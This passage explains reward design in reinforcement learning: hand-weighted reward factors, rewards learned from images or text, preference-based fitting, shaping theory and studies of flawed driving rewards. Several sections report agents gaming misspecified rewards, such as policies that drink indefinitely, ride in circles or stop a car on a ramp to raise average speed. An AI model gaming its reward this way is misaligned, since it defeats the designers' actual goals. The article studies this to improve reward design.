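# Hand-Chosen Reward Factors and Rewards Learned from Images or Text in Reinforcement Learning

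## Rewards, reward factors and raw observations

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a rule called the reward function gives it a number called the reward for what it did, and training adjusts the program so that later rewards are higher. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a home-cleaning robot that learns to put away a mug without being told how to move its arm. The robot earns positive reward for actions that bring the mug nearer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

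Someone has to decide what the reward depends on. One way is to choose measurable quantities, such as speed, collisions or energy used, and weight them by hand. Another is to train a model that computes the reward directly from camera images or text. Both are in use, which raises the questions of why researchers sought alternatives to hand-written rewards, who still relies on chosen quantities, and whether such quantities can work when the input is an image or text.

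### Policies, observations and returns

Researchers call the learning program an agent, and its rule for picking actions a policy. At each step the policy receives an observation and picks an action. The world changes in response, and the agent gets a reward and a new observation. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, separates the observation from the state of the world, which includes facts that no sensor picks up, though textbooks often treat the two as the same for simplicity. Two corridors in a maze can look the same to a robot, and a policy that uses only the current observation cannot tell them apart. The usual remedy is to give the policy the last few observations or some form of memory.

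Training aims at the total reward over time, which is known as the return:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 five steps ahead is worth about 5.9 now. Designers who care about distant consequences set γ close to 1. *Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.999 for simulated driving at ten steps per second, so a reward ten seconds away keeps about 90% of its value.

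Because the return is a sum of rewards, many small rewards can outweigh a single large one. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air–Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) addresses a case of this. Its robot, which has wheels and propellers, collects some reward at every step, and reaching the goal ends the run. A policy can therefore earn more by loitering near the goal than by reaching it. The designers raised the goal reward to make up for the later step rewards that the robot loses by finishing.

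All of this assumes what Murphy calls the reward hypothesis, that whatever people mean by a goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. He adds that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

### Reward factors and weights

A reward factor is one named, measurable quantity that enters a reward. Papers also call it a term, a feature, a component or a criterion. Each factor has a weight, the number that sets how much it counts against the others, and in the standard form the reward is a weighted sum:

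r(s) = w₁·f₁(s) + w₂·f₂(s) + … + wₙ·fₙ(s)

Here s is the situation, f₁ to fₙ are the factors and w₁ to wₙ the weights. (Many papers let the factors depend on the action and the next situation too.)

A delivery robot might have three reward factors: metres of progress toward the customer, collisions, and watt-hours of energy used. Its designer might set the weights at +0.1, −2 and −0.05, without discounting future rewards. On trip A, the robot goes the long way round a crowd, makes 100 metres of progress, hits nothing and uses 40 watt-hours, for a return of 10 − 0 − 2 = 8. On trip B, it cuts through the crowd and makes the same progress with one collision and 20 watt-hours, for a return of 10 − 2 − 1 = 7. Training will favour trip A because its return is higher.

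If the collision weight changes from −2 to −0.5, trip B scores 8.5 and wins, though neither trip has changed. By choosing the weights, the designer has decided, perhaps without noticing, how many watt-hours count as much as one collision. The number was 40 at the old weight and is ten at the new one. Only such ratios matter for ranking behaviour, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the order of the trips. Shi and Knox (2026) use this fact in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* to reduce the search for n weights to n − 1 unknowns.

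Published rewards look much like the made-up one. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) gives a robot that moves among people a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, −0.5 for hitting a person and −0.05 for hitting an object. The penalty for hitting a person is therefore ten times the penalty for hitting an object, and half the size of the reward for reaching the goal. The paper also adds a penalty for coming within 20 centimetres of someone, and factors for progress and turning, with small weights of 0.03 and 0.0075.

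The relative weights are stranger in *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026), where a small walking robot has to get through a maze. Progress has a weight of 50, reaching the goal adds 100, and touching a wall subtracts 0.5. Progress of 0.01 units, which the paper itself treats as a small advance, therefore offsets a wall contact. The reward also adds 0.02 per step for moving forward, mainly because the robot could otherwise avoid the wall penalty by standing still.

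"Measurable" also has to be read loosely. The energy factor for the robot with wheels and propellers comes from calibrated formulas that estimate the power its motors draw, leaving out its servos and auxiliary electronics. Some objectives cannot be measured directly. Shi and Knox give the example of passenger discomfort, for which a designer has to find a stand-in such as a satisfaction score.

A weighted sum of factors can express more goals than it may seem to, because each factor can be any function, linear or not. In *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026), for example, a mobile robot should drive at a set speed, neither faster nor slower. The designers use a factor that peaks at that speed, and the reward is still a linear combination of the factors. Shi and Knox defend linear rewards on this ground, following an argument that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made in 2000, and add that linear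 rewards are easier for people to interpret.

Reward shaping means adding reward for intermediate behaviour to speed up learning. In Murphy's example, a designer rewards a soccer-playing agent for touching the ball as well as for winning. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. The soccer agent might do this by touching the ball again and again.

### What the policy receives and what enters the reward

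A phrase like "reinforcement learning from pixels" describes only what the policy receives, not what the reward is computed from or whether the reward was learned from data. Discussions often conflate these three choices.

*V-Simba* (2026) defines visual reinforcement learning as the case where the agent has no access to the true state and gets pixels instead. Pixels are a raw observation: unprocessed input with no named quantities extracted from it. In that same definition, though, the reward remains a function of the true state. Khandate (2026), in *Echo*, puts both inputs into one expression. Training maximises the discounted sum of

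R(sₜ, π(oₜ))

where the policy π takes the observation oₜ, and the reward R takes the state sₜ and the action that the policy chose. In a simulator sₜ is privileged state, meaning exact facts such as positions and speeds that a deployed system could not measure. The arrangement works because only training needs the reward. Once training is over, the designer can throw the reward function away and ship a policy that needs nothing but a camera.

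The combinations vary a good deal in practice:

| System | What the policy receives | What enters the reward | Where the reward came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving (Yin and colleagues) | Four camera views of 96 × 54 pixels, plus the car's own readings | Exact position, speed and distance from the lane centre, among others | Eleven factors chosen by hand |
| Mobile robot (*Decoupling Task and Behavior*) | Laser range readings, position, speed, planned path, goal | Goal reached, speed, progress along the path, among others | Factors chosen by hand |
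| Pokémon player (a case in Dharna and colleagues) | Screen images | Screen images, compared with earlier ones | A hand-written rule that pays for new-looking screens |
| Minecraft player (a case in Murphy) | Screen images | Recent screen images and a goal in words | A model trained on videos with text |

The driving row is the clearest example of a policy that has to act on pixels while its reward uses exact quantities. Yin and colleagues removed the distance to the lane centre from the policy's inputs because a real car could not measure it, but kept it in the reward. In the Pokémon row, by contrast, the reward uses raw images, although nobody trained a reward model.

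Privileged state can also enter through the policy, where it causes problems. *One Phase Is Enough* (2026) compares two ways to train a robot policy that works from camera images. In the direct way, the policy receives images and readings from the robot's own body, and training raises its return. In the two-phase way, a teacher policy first learns with object positions and velocities as input, and then a student learns to copy the teacher's actions from images. The student's training does not directly optimize return. Khandate notes that the teacher may act on information the student cannot observe, which makes some of the teacher's decisions hard to copy.

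A reward that uses facts hidden from the policy doesn't have this problem, at least not in the same form. Suppose the reward penalizes a simulated car for hitting a pedestrian who was behind a wall. The policy can't learn to steer around someone it can't see, but it can learn to slow down where its view is blocked, and Yin and colleagues report that theirs does. Outside a simulator, the reward itself is harder to compute, because nobody supplies exact positions and a designer who wants factors has to extract them from sensor data first.

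Rewards range from hand-written to fully learned. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives a hand-written example, the reward for a standard simulated walker, whose designers combined staying upright, moving forward and a penalty on effort. Shi and Knox have people work out the factors and then fit the weights to people's choices. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, let language models propose the factors too, though the result is still a weighted sum that a person can read. A fully learned reward comes from a neural network, called a reward model, that takes the observation, video or text and outputs the reward, with no named factors in between. For text, there is also an intermediate option called a rubric, a list of written criteria that a language model checks one by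 one.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Fitting weights or a whole reward model requires data about what people want. Most people find it much easier to say which of two trips was better than to give one trip a score of 7.3. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) therefore uses comparisons. A person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. The method discards declined pairs and counts equal pairs as half a vote for each clip.

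A formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, links these choices to a reward. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it as the prevalent approach and write it this way:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

R(A) and R(B) are the returns of the two clips or trips. With the delivery robot's original weights, R(A) = 8 and R(B) = 7. Then exp(7 − 8) is about 0.37, and the predicted chance that a person prefers the careful trip is 1 / 1.37, or 73%. Equal returns would give 50%, and a gap of three points would give 95%. The 2017 paper compares this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

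Fitting a reward means using the formula in reverse, to estimate the unknown returns from the known choices. Suppose the current guess for the collision weight is −0.5, so that trip A scores 8 and trip B scores 8.5. The formula then gives A a 38% chance of being picked, but the person picks A. The standard penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice, so the penalty here is 0.97. Moving the collision weight to −2 lowers the penalty to 0.31. An optimiser makes many small adjustments of this kind to lower the total penalty over all the comparisons. R can be a weighted sum, as it is here, or a neural network with millions of parameters, and the arithmetic on the two returns is the same in both cases.

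The formula uses only the difference between returns, so we cannot tell from comparisons whether a trip was good in absolute terms. Adding 5 to both returns changes no prediction. The size of the difference reflects how consistently people choose. For example, if 73 of 100 people prefer trip A, the best-fitting difference is about 1.

The model also assumes that people err more often when the returns are close, and at exactly the rate the formula gives. Yu and colleagues note that this may not be true and describe alternatives. One gives more weight to decisive moments in a clip. Another assumes that people judge how far each action fell short of the best available one. When a language model makes the comparisons, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave noise out of the model and look for weights under which the preferred option always scores higher.

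Kaufmann and colleagues raise a different worry, which would remain even if the model of people were right. Researchers fit the reward to predict choices between clips, but then use it to train a policy, and a reward that predicts choices well may still lead to a suboptimal policy.

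## Writing a reward by hand and why designers sought alternatives

Most designers write a reward by trial and error. They pick some factors, guess a weight for each, train a policy and watch what it does. If the delivery robot creeps along or clips corners, they change a weight or add a factor and train again, until the behaviour looks right. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published driving systems, and all eight teams that described their design process said they had used trial and error.

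Designers test a hand-written reward only in a narrow setting, often with one learning algorithm and short training runs. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers train the final policy for longer than any policy they watched while tuning the reward. They add that using the same reward later to compare algorithms will favour the algorithm the designer used when tuning.

### Thirty practitioners on a small grid

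Booth and colleagues studied the results of trial and error on a task called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves for 200 steps around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its goal is to be hungry on as few steps as possible. It is hungry on any step unless it ate on the step before. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 per step. Under a good policy, the agent walks to the water, drinks, walks to the food and eats until it is thirsty again, then returns to the water.

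A reward for this task is a set of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The plain version gives 1 for every step when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise.

The 30 participants were mostly doctoral students, and all of them had used reinforcement learning, done research on it or taken a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and those whose agents finished in the top ten earned a $10 bonus. Every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward, yet 97% of the participants added shaping.

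The researchers then computed the best possible policy under each submitted reward, which ruled out poor learning as the cause of bad results. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards (83%) led to the right behaviour. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 (47%) did. The other 16 participants had written rewards whose best policies did not do the task, even though the grid had at most 36 squares.

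For example, one participant assigned −1 to being hungry and thirsty, −0.35 to being only thirsty, +0.3 to being only hungry and +1 to being neither. The participant had ranked the four situations from worst to best, but training maximises the sum of rewards over all steps. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 at every step, while one that walks to the food risks −1 per step if it gets thirsty again on the way. The best policy under this reward is to drink indefinitely.

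Most participants (83%) talked about reward this way, as a grade for each situation, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up. One participant remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still submitted a reward that gave 0.5 for that state. This reward worked for adjacent corners and failed for opposite ones.

The study also looked for overfitting, where a reward suits one algorithm and does badly with others. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was right for the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, the discarded reward gave about 28 steps without hunger per episode with the DDQN algorithm, and the submitted one gave 0.2. The test is strict, though, because a submitted reward counts as overfit if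 it does four steps per episode worse than a discarded one with a single algorithm, even one the participant never meant to use.

A larger computer experiment supports this. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 versions of the four-number reward. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 reshuffled the ranking of the rewards almost completely, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Each score was an average over only ten runs, which adds noise and lowers the correlation somewhat. But when the researchers reran the most extreme cases 1,000 times, the differences remained.

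All this comes from one toy task, chosen partly because everyone can agree on what success means in it. Designers of real systems often have no agreed definition of success.

### Published driving rewards

Driving is a harder case. Knox and colleagues collected 19 published papers on it, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They picked ten arbitrarily and tried to reconstruct each reward in full. Only one of the ten papers gave all the necessary details, so they mostly had to write to the researchers. They then applied eight sanity checks, such as whether the reward omits an outcome that people care about, and whether it counts the same outcome twice, as when a collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both cover the same dent.

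They judged that 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping and that two more arguably did. The shaped rewards encouraged cars to keep to the centre of the lane, overtake, steer straight or avoid changing lanes. This behaviour is usually good driving, but not in every situation. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers studied closely, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the reward for the task itself.

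Another check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would choose the parked car. The two returns could be calculated for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return.

For example, suppose a reward gives +0.01 per metre of progress and −5 for a collision, and a collision ends the trip. A car that crashes every 600 metres earns 6 − 5 = +1 per trip, while a parked car earns 0, so training will favour the car that crashes. The penalty makes parking the better choice only for cars that crash more often than once every 500 metres, though the designer may well have thought it was severe because it is 500 times the reward for a metre. If the designer wants a car to stay parked unless it can drive 500 kilometres per crash, the penalty has to be −5,000.

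Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the nine published rewards too. None required a car to drive as safely as a drunk American aged 16 or 17, by their rough estimate. Even under the strictest reward, driving would still score higher than parking at 2,000 times that crash rate. One of the rewards came from a racing game, where real-world safety doesn't apply. The calculation also used estimated trip lengths and speeds and left out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error.

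One practical argument for weak collision penalties is that a realistic penalty can keep a policy from learning to drive. A policy that has just started training crashes constantly, so its best option under a realistic penalty is to stay parked. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they don't think it justifies a weak penalty in the final reward. A designer could instead start from a policy that already drives passably, or begin with a small collision weight and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

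Later reviews suggest that habits have changed slowly. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) still found many rewards that gave the same fixed penalty for a low-speed scrape as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. In *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) surveyed about 100 papers that use the CARLA driving simulator. Deviation from the lane centre, collisions and speed were among the most common reward factors.

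### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Shaping doesn't have to distort the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of it that leaves the best policy as it was. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that gives every state a number, typically higher for states nearer the goal. Each move from a state s to the next state s′ then earns an extra reward of

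F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains when it moves to a state of higher potential and pays when it moves back.

Over a run of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γ·Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²·Φ(s₂) − γ·Φ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀ·Φ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹·Φ(s_T₋₁)]

Each potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel and leave γᵀ·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a run can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's return from a given start shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies does not change.

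Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example with a bicycle. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and every other move gives −1. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move toward the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so riding forward and back gains 1 each time. Without discounting, the agent collects more reward by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. If the designer instead assigns potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to successive positions and adds the change in potential to each move's reward, a move back also loses 3, and the round trip totals −2, as it did before shaping. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had run into the same problem with a more complicated bicycle task. They rewarded driving toward the goal without punishing driving away from it, and their agent rode in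 circles around the starting point.

The +0.01 per metre in the crash example looks like shaping, and while the car is moving it behaves like a difference of potentials, because driving away from the destination loses what driving toward it gained. But a car that crashes after 600 metres keeps its 6 points. If the designer set the potential to zero at the end of every run, as the theorem requires, the crash would cancel those 6 points. The trip would then score −5, which is worse than the parked car's 0. The designer would have to add a separate reward for arriving, since that is the purpose of the trip.

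Potential-based shaping works like a first guess about which states are promising. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding the potential to the starting estimates has exactly the same effect on learning as giving the agent the shaping rewards. The choice of potential can therefore speed up or slow down learning, but it doesn't change the agent's ultimate objective.

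Most shaping in practice has no such guarantee. A penalty for being off-centre in the lane, or for turning the wheel, applies at every step, and no later reward cancels it. Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing about how the environment responds to actions, any shaping that depends on states and actions but lacks the potential form can change the best policy in some environment. Designers often want to give advice about how to act, such as "steer gently", which is awkward to express through a potential because a potential only assigns a number to each state.

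The gain in speed may also be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares the two kinds of shaping on a humanoid robot and notes that robotics has relied mostly on the ordinary kind. The robot learned only marginally faster with potential-based shaping, but learning was much less sensitive to the size of the shaping terms, which matters when a designer guesses the weights. The guarantee covers only the shaping, so if the original reward is wrong, the best policy under it stays wrong.

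### Small errors and larger networks

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately wrote faulty rewards to test what happens when a reward is slightly wrong. They used simulations of road traffic, a COVID epidemic and insulin dosing, plus the Atari game Riverraid. For each, they defined a "true" reward and one or more flawed substitutes, nine in all. Some substitutes had the right factors but a wrong weight. Others replaced or dropped a factor, and one measured the right thing in only part of the road network. They trained policies on the substitutes, using neural networks of different sizes, and scored them on the true reward.

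The true reward fell as the networks grew in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell suddenly at a certain size, as the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour.

The clearest case involves cars joining a highway. The true reward penalised long average commutes, and the substitute rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger ones learned to stop the merging car on the ramp, which can raise the average speed. For example, suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If merging slows everyone to 22 metres per second, the average is 22. If the ramp car stays put and the rest drive at 25, the average is 23.75. The substitute reward goes up, but the average commute gets longer because the ramp car never arrives.

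A designer who tunes a reward by trial and error with a small network may see nothing wrong with it until somebody trains a larger network on the same reward. Checking that the substitute reward usually agrees with the true reward doesn't help much either, since the two were positively correlated in most of the cases. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

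The researchers chose the faults, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often hand-written rewards fail. The networks were also tiny by today's standards (one, in a case where the true reward did not fall, had a single layer of four units). As networks grew, the true reward fell in one of the four cases with a wrong weight and in four of the five with a wrong, missing or partly measured factor. It fell in one more wrong-weight case when training went on for longer. Nine cases are too few to settle the matter, but they are weak evidence that choosing the factors deserves at least as much care as tuning the weights.

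Later theoretical work made the problem look harder. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* shows that natural ways of simplifying a reward often leave room for reward hacking, and concludes that a substitute reward must meet demanding standards before it is safe to optimise. To help catch errors before training, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a score for how well a reward's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's. This is close to the parked-car check, applied to many comparisons at once, and it is only as reliable as the person's stated preferences.

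### Reasons for leaving hand design

Researchers had several separate reasons to look for alternatives, and no single alternative answers all of them.

The most obvious reason to seek alternatives is the labour of writing a reward by hand. Participants in the Hungry Thirsty study each tried about four rewards in an hour, on a task where training an agent takes minutes. On a large task, each revision can require a long training run, and someone has to watch the result and work out which weight caused the problem. Fitting the weights to people's choices, as Shi and Knox do, automates part of this work, and other researchers use language models to revise the reward code.

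Hand-written rewards are also open to reward hacking. People write a reward with certain behaviour in mind, but training can find high-scoring behaviour they never pictured, such as parking a car on a ramp to raise the average speed. Learning the reward doesn't remove this problem, and at best it replaces known loopholes with unknown ones. Pan and colleagues point to earlier Atari experiments in which agents trained against a fixed learned reward reached high predicted scores but low actual ones.

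Hand-written rewards also transfer poorly. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that designers make sure a reward works in the training situations they think of, but that it may fail in others, such as on a new type of terrain. They propose treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, and having the agent act cautiously in situations that evidence doesn't cover. The Hungry Thirsty results fit their argument, since moving the food to the opposite corner broke 11 of the 25 rewards that had worked. Designers also can't easily predict where a reward will fail. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) presents a method for finding revealing test situations, and one such situation was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the reward led the car to crash. Different tasks also need different factors. Li, Jin and colleagues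 (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, note that parking depends on the final position and racing on lap time, and that hand-set weights are difficult to generalise across tasks.

The remaining reason is that some factors are hard to measure. Software that extracts factors from sensor data makes mistakes with some and cannot extract others. Abouelazm and colleagues give the example of collision damage, which some rewards use as a penalty and which is available in simulation but extremely difficult to calculate on a real road. One of the rewards that Knox and colleagues examined sets a target speed using the simulator's internal data on traffic lights and obstacles. Some tasks have no obvious quantity to measure. No standard sensor detects whether a shirt is neatly folded, though anyone can tell from a photograph. The difficulty of measurement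 is the strongest reason to train a reward model on images, because it would remain even if designers had unlimited patience and chose every weight correctly.

### Rewarding outcomes

Some of these faults come from rewarding a method instead of a result, and a designer can avoid them while still writing rewards by hand. Knox and colleagues condense the advice of the standard textbooks into a rule: "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." A car should gain reward for arriving and lose it for hitting things, and it should learn through training whether to drive in the middle of the lane. If training needs hints, the designer can add them as a separate term, preferably using potential-based shaping, and report the two returns separately.

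There is some evidence that this works. In the Hungry Thirsty experiments, researchers compared 107 rewards written by participants. For two of the four algorithms, the best reward simply gave 1 for every step without hunger. In driving, Li and colleagues describe CaRL, a system that mainly rewards completing the route. It handles infractions by ending the run or multiplying the reward by a penalty, and they report that training scales better with this simpler reward. A car can't offset a multiplied penalty simply by making more progress in the same step, as it could if the penalty were a fixed deduction.

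Outcome-based rewards are often sparse. A policy that never reaches its destination gets no signal about whether it came close, and Li and colleagues find that this is why shaping still helps in practice, despite its theoretical faults. It also isn't always clear which outcome to measure. Knox and colleagues consider rewarding a car for the share of the route it completes, and compare a taxi service that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both earn the same progress reward on average, but the researchers would much rather use the second. Rewarding an outcome is also not an option when the designer can't measure it.

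Even good outcome measures come in different units, so the designer still has to decide how much each one counts. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, which would make separate weights unnecessary. Officials already do this for small reductions in the risk of death, using a figure called the value of a statistical life, which the US Department of Transportation put at $11.6 million in 2020. But nobody publishes a price for the moment of fear a passenger feels when a car brakes later than they would have, so the designer has to get that weight from somewhere else.

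## Fitting the weights of chosen factors to human choices

Weights can be estimated from how people already behave. Drivers trade speed against comfort and safety on every trip, though few could put that trade-off into numbers. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) say that they can drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward for driving well. They propose that people name the factors and an algorithm find the weights from what people do. Later methods also use people's answers to questions.

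### Weights from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual problem of finding good behaviour for a given reward. It starts from good behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell presented algorithms for this and identified the main difficulty, which is that a great many rewards explain the same behaviour.

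Suppose a person steers the delivery robot along trip A, the long way round the crowd, instead of trip B. With the other weights as before, trip A scores 8 and trip B scores 9 plus the collision weight. Any collision weight below −1 makes trip A score higher, so −2 and −2,000 both explain the person's choice. Setting every weight to zero also explains it, because then all trips score the same and no choice is a mistake.

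Ng and Russell used two rules of thumb, described in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, to choose among the rewards that could explain an expert's demonstrations. They looked for a reward that made the expert's action better than the next-best action by as much as possible, and they penalised large rewards. Both rules are easy to compute with, but they are assumptions about what rewards look like, and the demonstrations don't support them over other rules.

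Abbeel and Ng showed that a robot can do as well as the expert without anyone finding the true weights. When the reward is a weighted sum, the expected return of a policy π is

w₁·μ₁(π) + w₂·μ₂(π) + … + wₙ·μₙ(π)

where μ₁(π) is the discounted total of factor 1 that the policy accumulates on average, and so on. If the robot matches the expert's average total on every factor, the two have the same expected return under any weights at all. That includes the expert's own weights, whatever they are.

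Their algorithm works toward this match in rounds, starting with an arbitrary policy. Each round, it finds the weights (within a size limit) under which the expert beats every policy so far by the widest margin, then trains a new policy on those weights. If the policies so far collide more often than the expert, the next weights will tend to penalize collisions more. The algorithm stops when no weights put the expert ahead of all the policies by more than a chosen tolerance. A person can then pick one of the policies, or the robot can draw one at random before each trip, with probabilities that bring its average totals close to the expert's.

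Abbeel and Ng tried this on a simulated highway with 15 factors, five for the car's position across the road and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" style of hitting as many cars as possible. The learned policies visibly copied all five. The fitted collision weight was −0.08 for the careful style and +0.23 for the nasty one. It is reassuring that the weights' signs match the styles, but the theory offers no guarantee about the weights, and the researchers had no true reward to score the policies against.

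The weights themselves matter to anyone who wants to read or reuse them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out a further ambiguity. Many policies have the same average totals, and some of them favour particular routes for no reason found in the data. They therefore match the totals while otherwise spreading probability over routes as evenly as possible. The probability of a route is then proportional to exp(reward), so routes with equal rewards are equally likely. With only two routes, this is again the Bradley–Terry formula.

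The researchers fitted the model to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The 22 factors included miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. On trips not used for fitting, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route on average, compared with 72% for a prediction based only on travel time. That is a modest gain, but the weights are also useful in themselves, because the researchers could convert them into seconds and so estimate from the drivers' choices how much a feature such as a left turn counted against a route. Each extra road segment, for instance, counted as 1.4 seconds against a route, in addition to the segment's other penalties.

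However, people sometimes want a machine to behave differently from them. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, cite a finding that people don't want an autonomous car to drive as aggressively as they do. They also note that most people find it hard to steer a robot arm with many joints, so their demonstrations are poor. People can more easily choose between two finished motions than demonstrate one.

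### Weights from comparisons

Each comparison rules out some of the possible weights. Suppose a car's reward has two factors, speed and comfort, with positive weights w₁ and w₂. Only the ratio w₂/w₁ affects the ranking of rides, and before the first comparison it could be any positive number.

A passenger compares two rides and prefers the one that is 2 units faster and 1 unit less comfortable, a difference of (+2, −1). If w₁ is the weight on speed and w₂ the weight on comfort, then 2w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0, so w₂/w₁ ≤ 2. The passenger then rejects a ride that differs from its alternative by (+1, −1), so w₁ − w₂ ≤ 0 and w₂/w₁ ≥ 1. The ratio must therefore lie between 1 and 2. A choice between rides that differ by (+3, −2) would cut that range in half at 1.5, and ten such halvings would narrow it to a width of about 0.001.

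With more factors, the possible weights form a space with one dimension per factor. Each answer rules out all the weights on one side of a flat boundary through the origin.

Halving the range works only if people answer correctly, and the questions that halve it best can be the hardest to answer. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car learning how fast to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether the passenger would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 splits the range in half, but no passenger can tell the two speeds apart.

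To allow for errors, Bıyık and colleagues assign a probability to every setting of the weights. An answer lowers the probability of settings that disagree with it but doesn't rule them out. An established rule for choosing the next question, called volume removal, favours questions whose possible answers all look equally likely. They proved that this rule counts a useless question, showing someone the same ride twice, as ideal because each answer has a probability of exactly 50%.

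Their replacement, information gain, is the uncertainty about how the person will answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the person's weights were known. For two identical rides, both quantities are 1 bit, so the information gain is 0. If half of the plausible weights clearly favour one ride and the other half clearly favour the other, the answer is just as hard to predict, but a person who knows what they want can answer easily. The information gain is then 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the most that any choice between two options can yield.

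Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules on 15 people with two simulated tasks and on 12 people with a real robot arm. Participants found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. On the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour from the information-gain weights.

One bit per question is still slow, so Palan and colleagues estimate the weights roughly from a demonstration, then refine them with comparisons. Fifteen people used this method to teach a real robot arm to reach for a target while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each gave one demonstration and answered 15 questions. They also trained the arm with five demonstrations and no questions, and they generally judged that version worse at the task. In several cases, training on demonstrations alone put so much weight on avoiding the obstacle that the arm never reached for the target when the obstacle was closer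 than in training. But participants didn't find the combined method any easier, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question.

### Choosing the factors systematically

All these methods start from a given list of factors. Shi and Knox instead start with a description of the task in ordinary language and work toward a reward in three steps.

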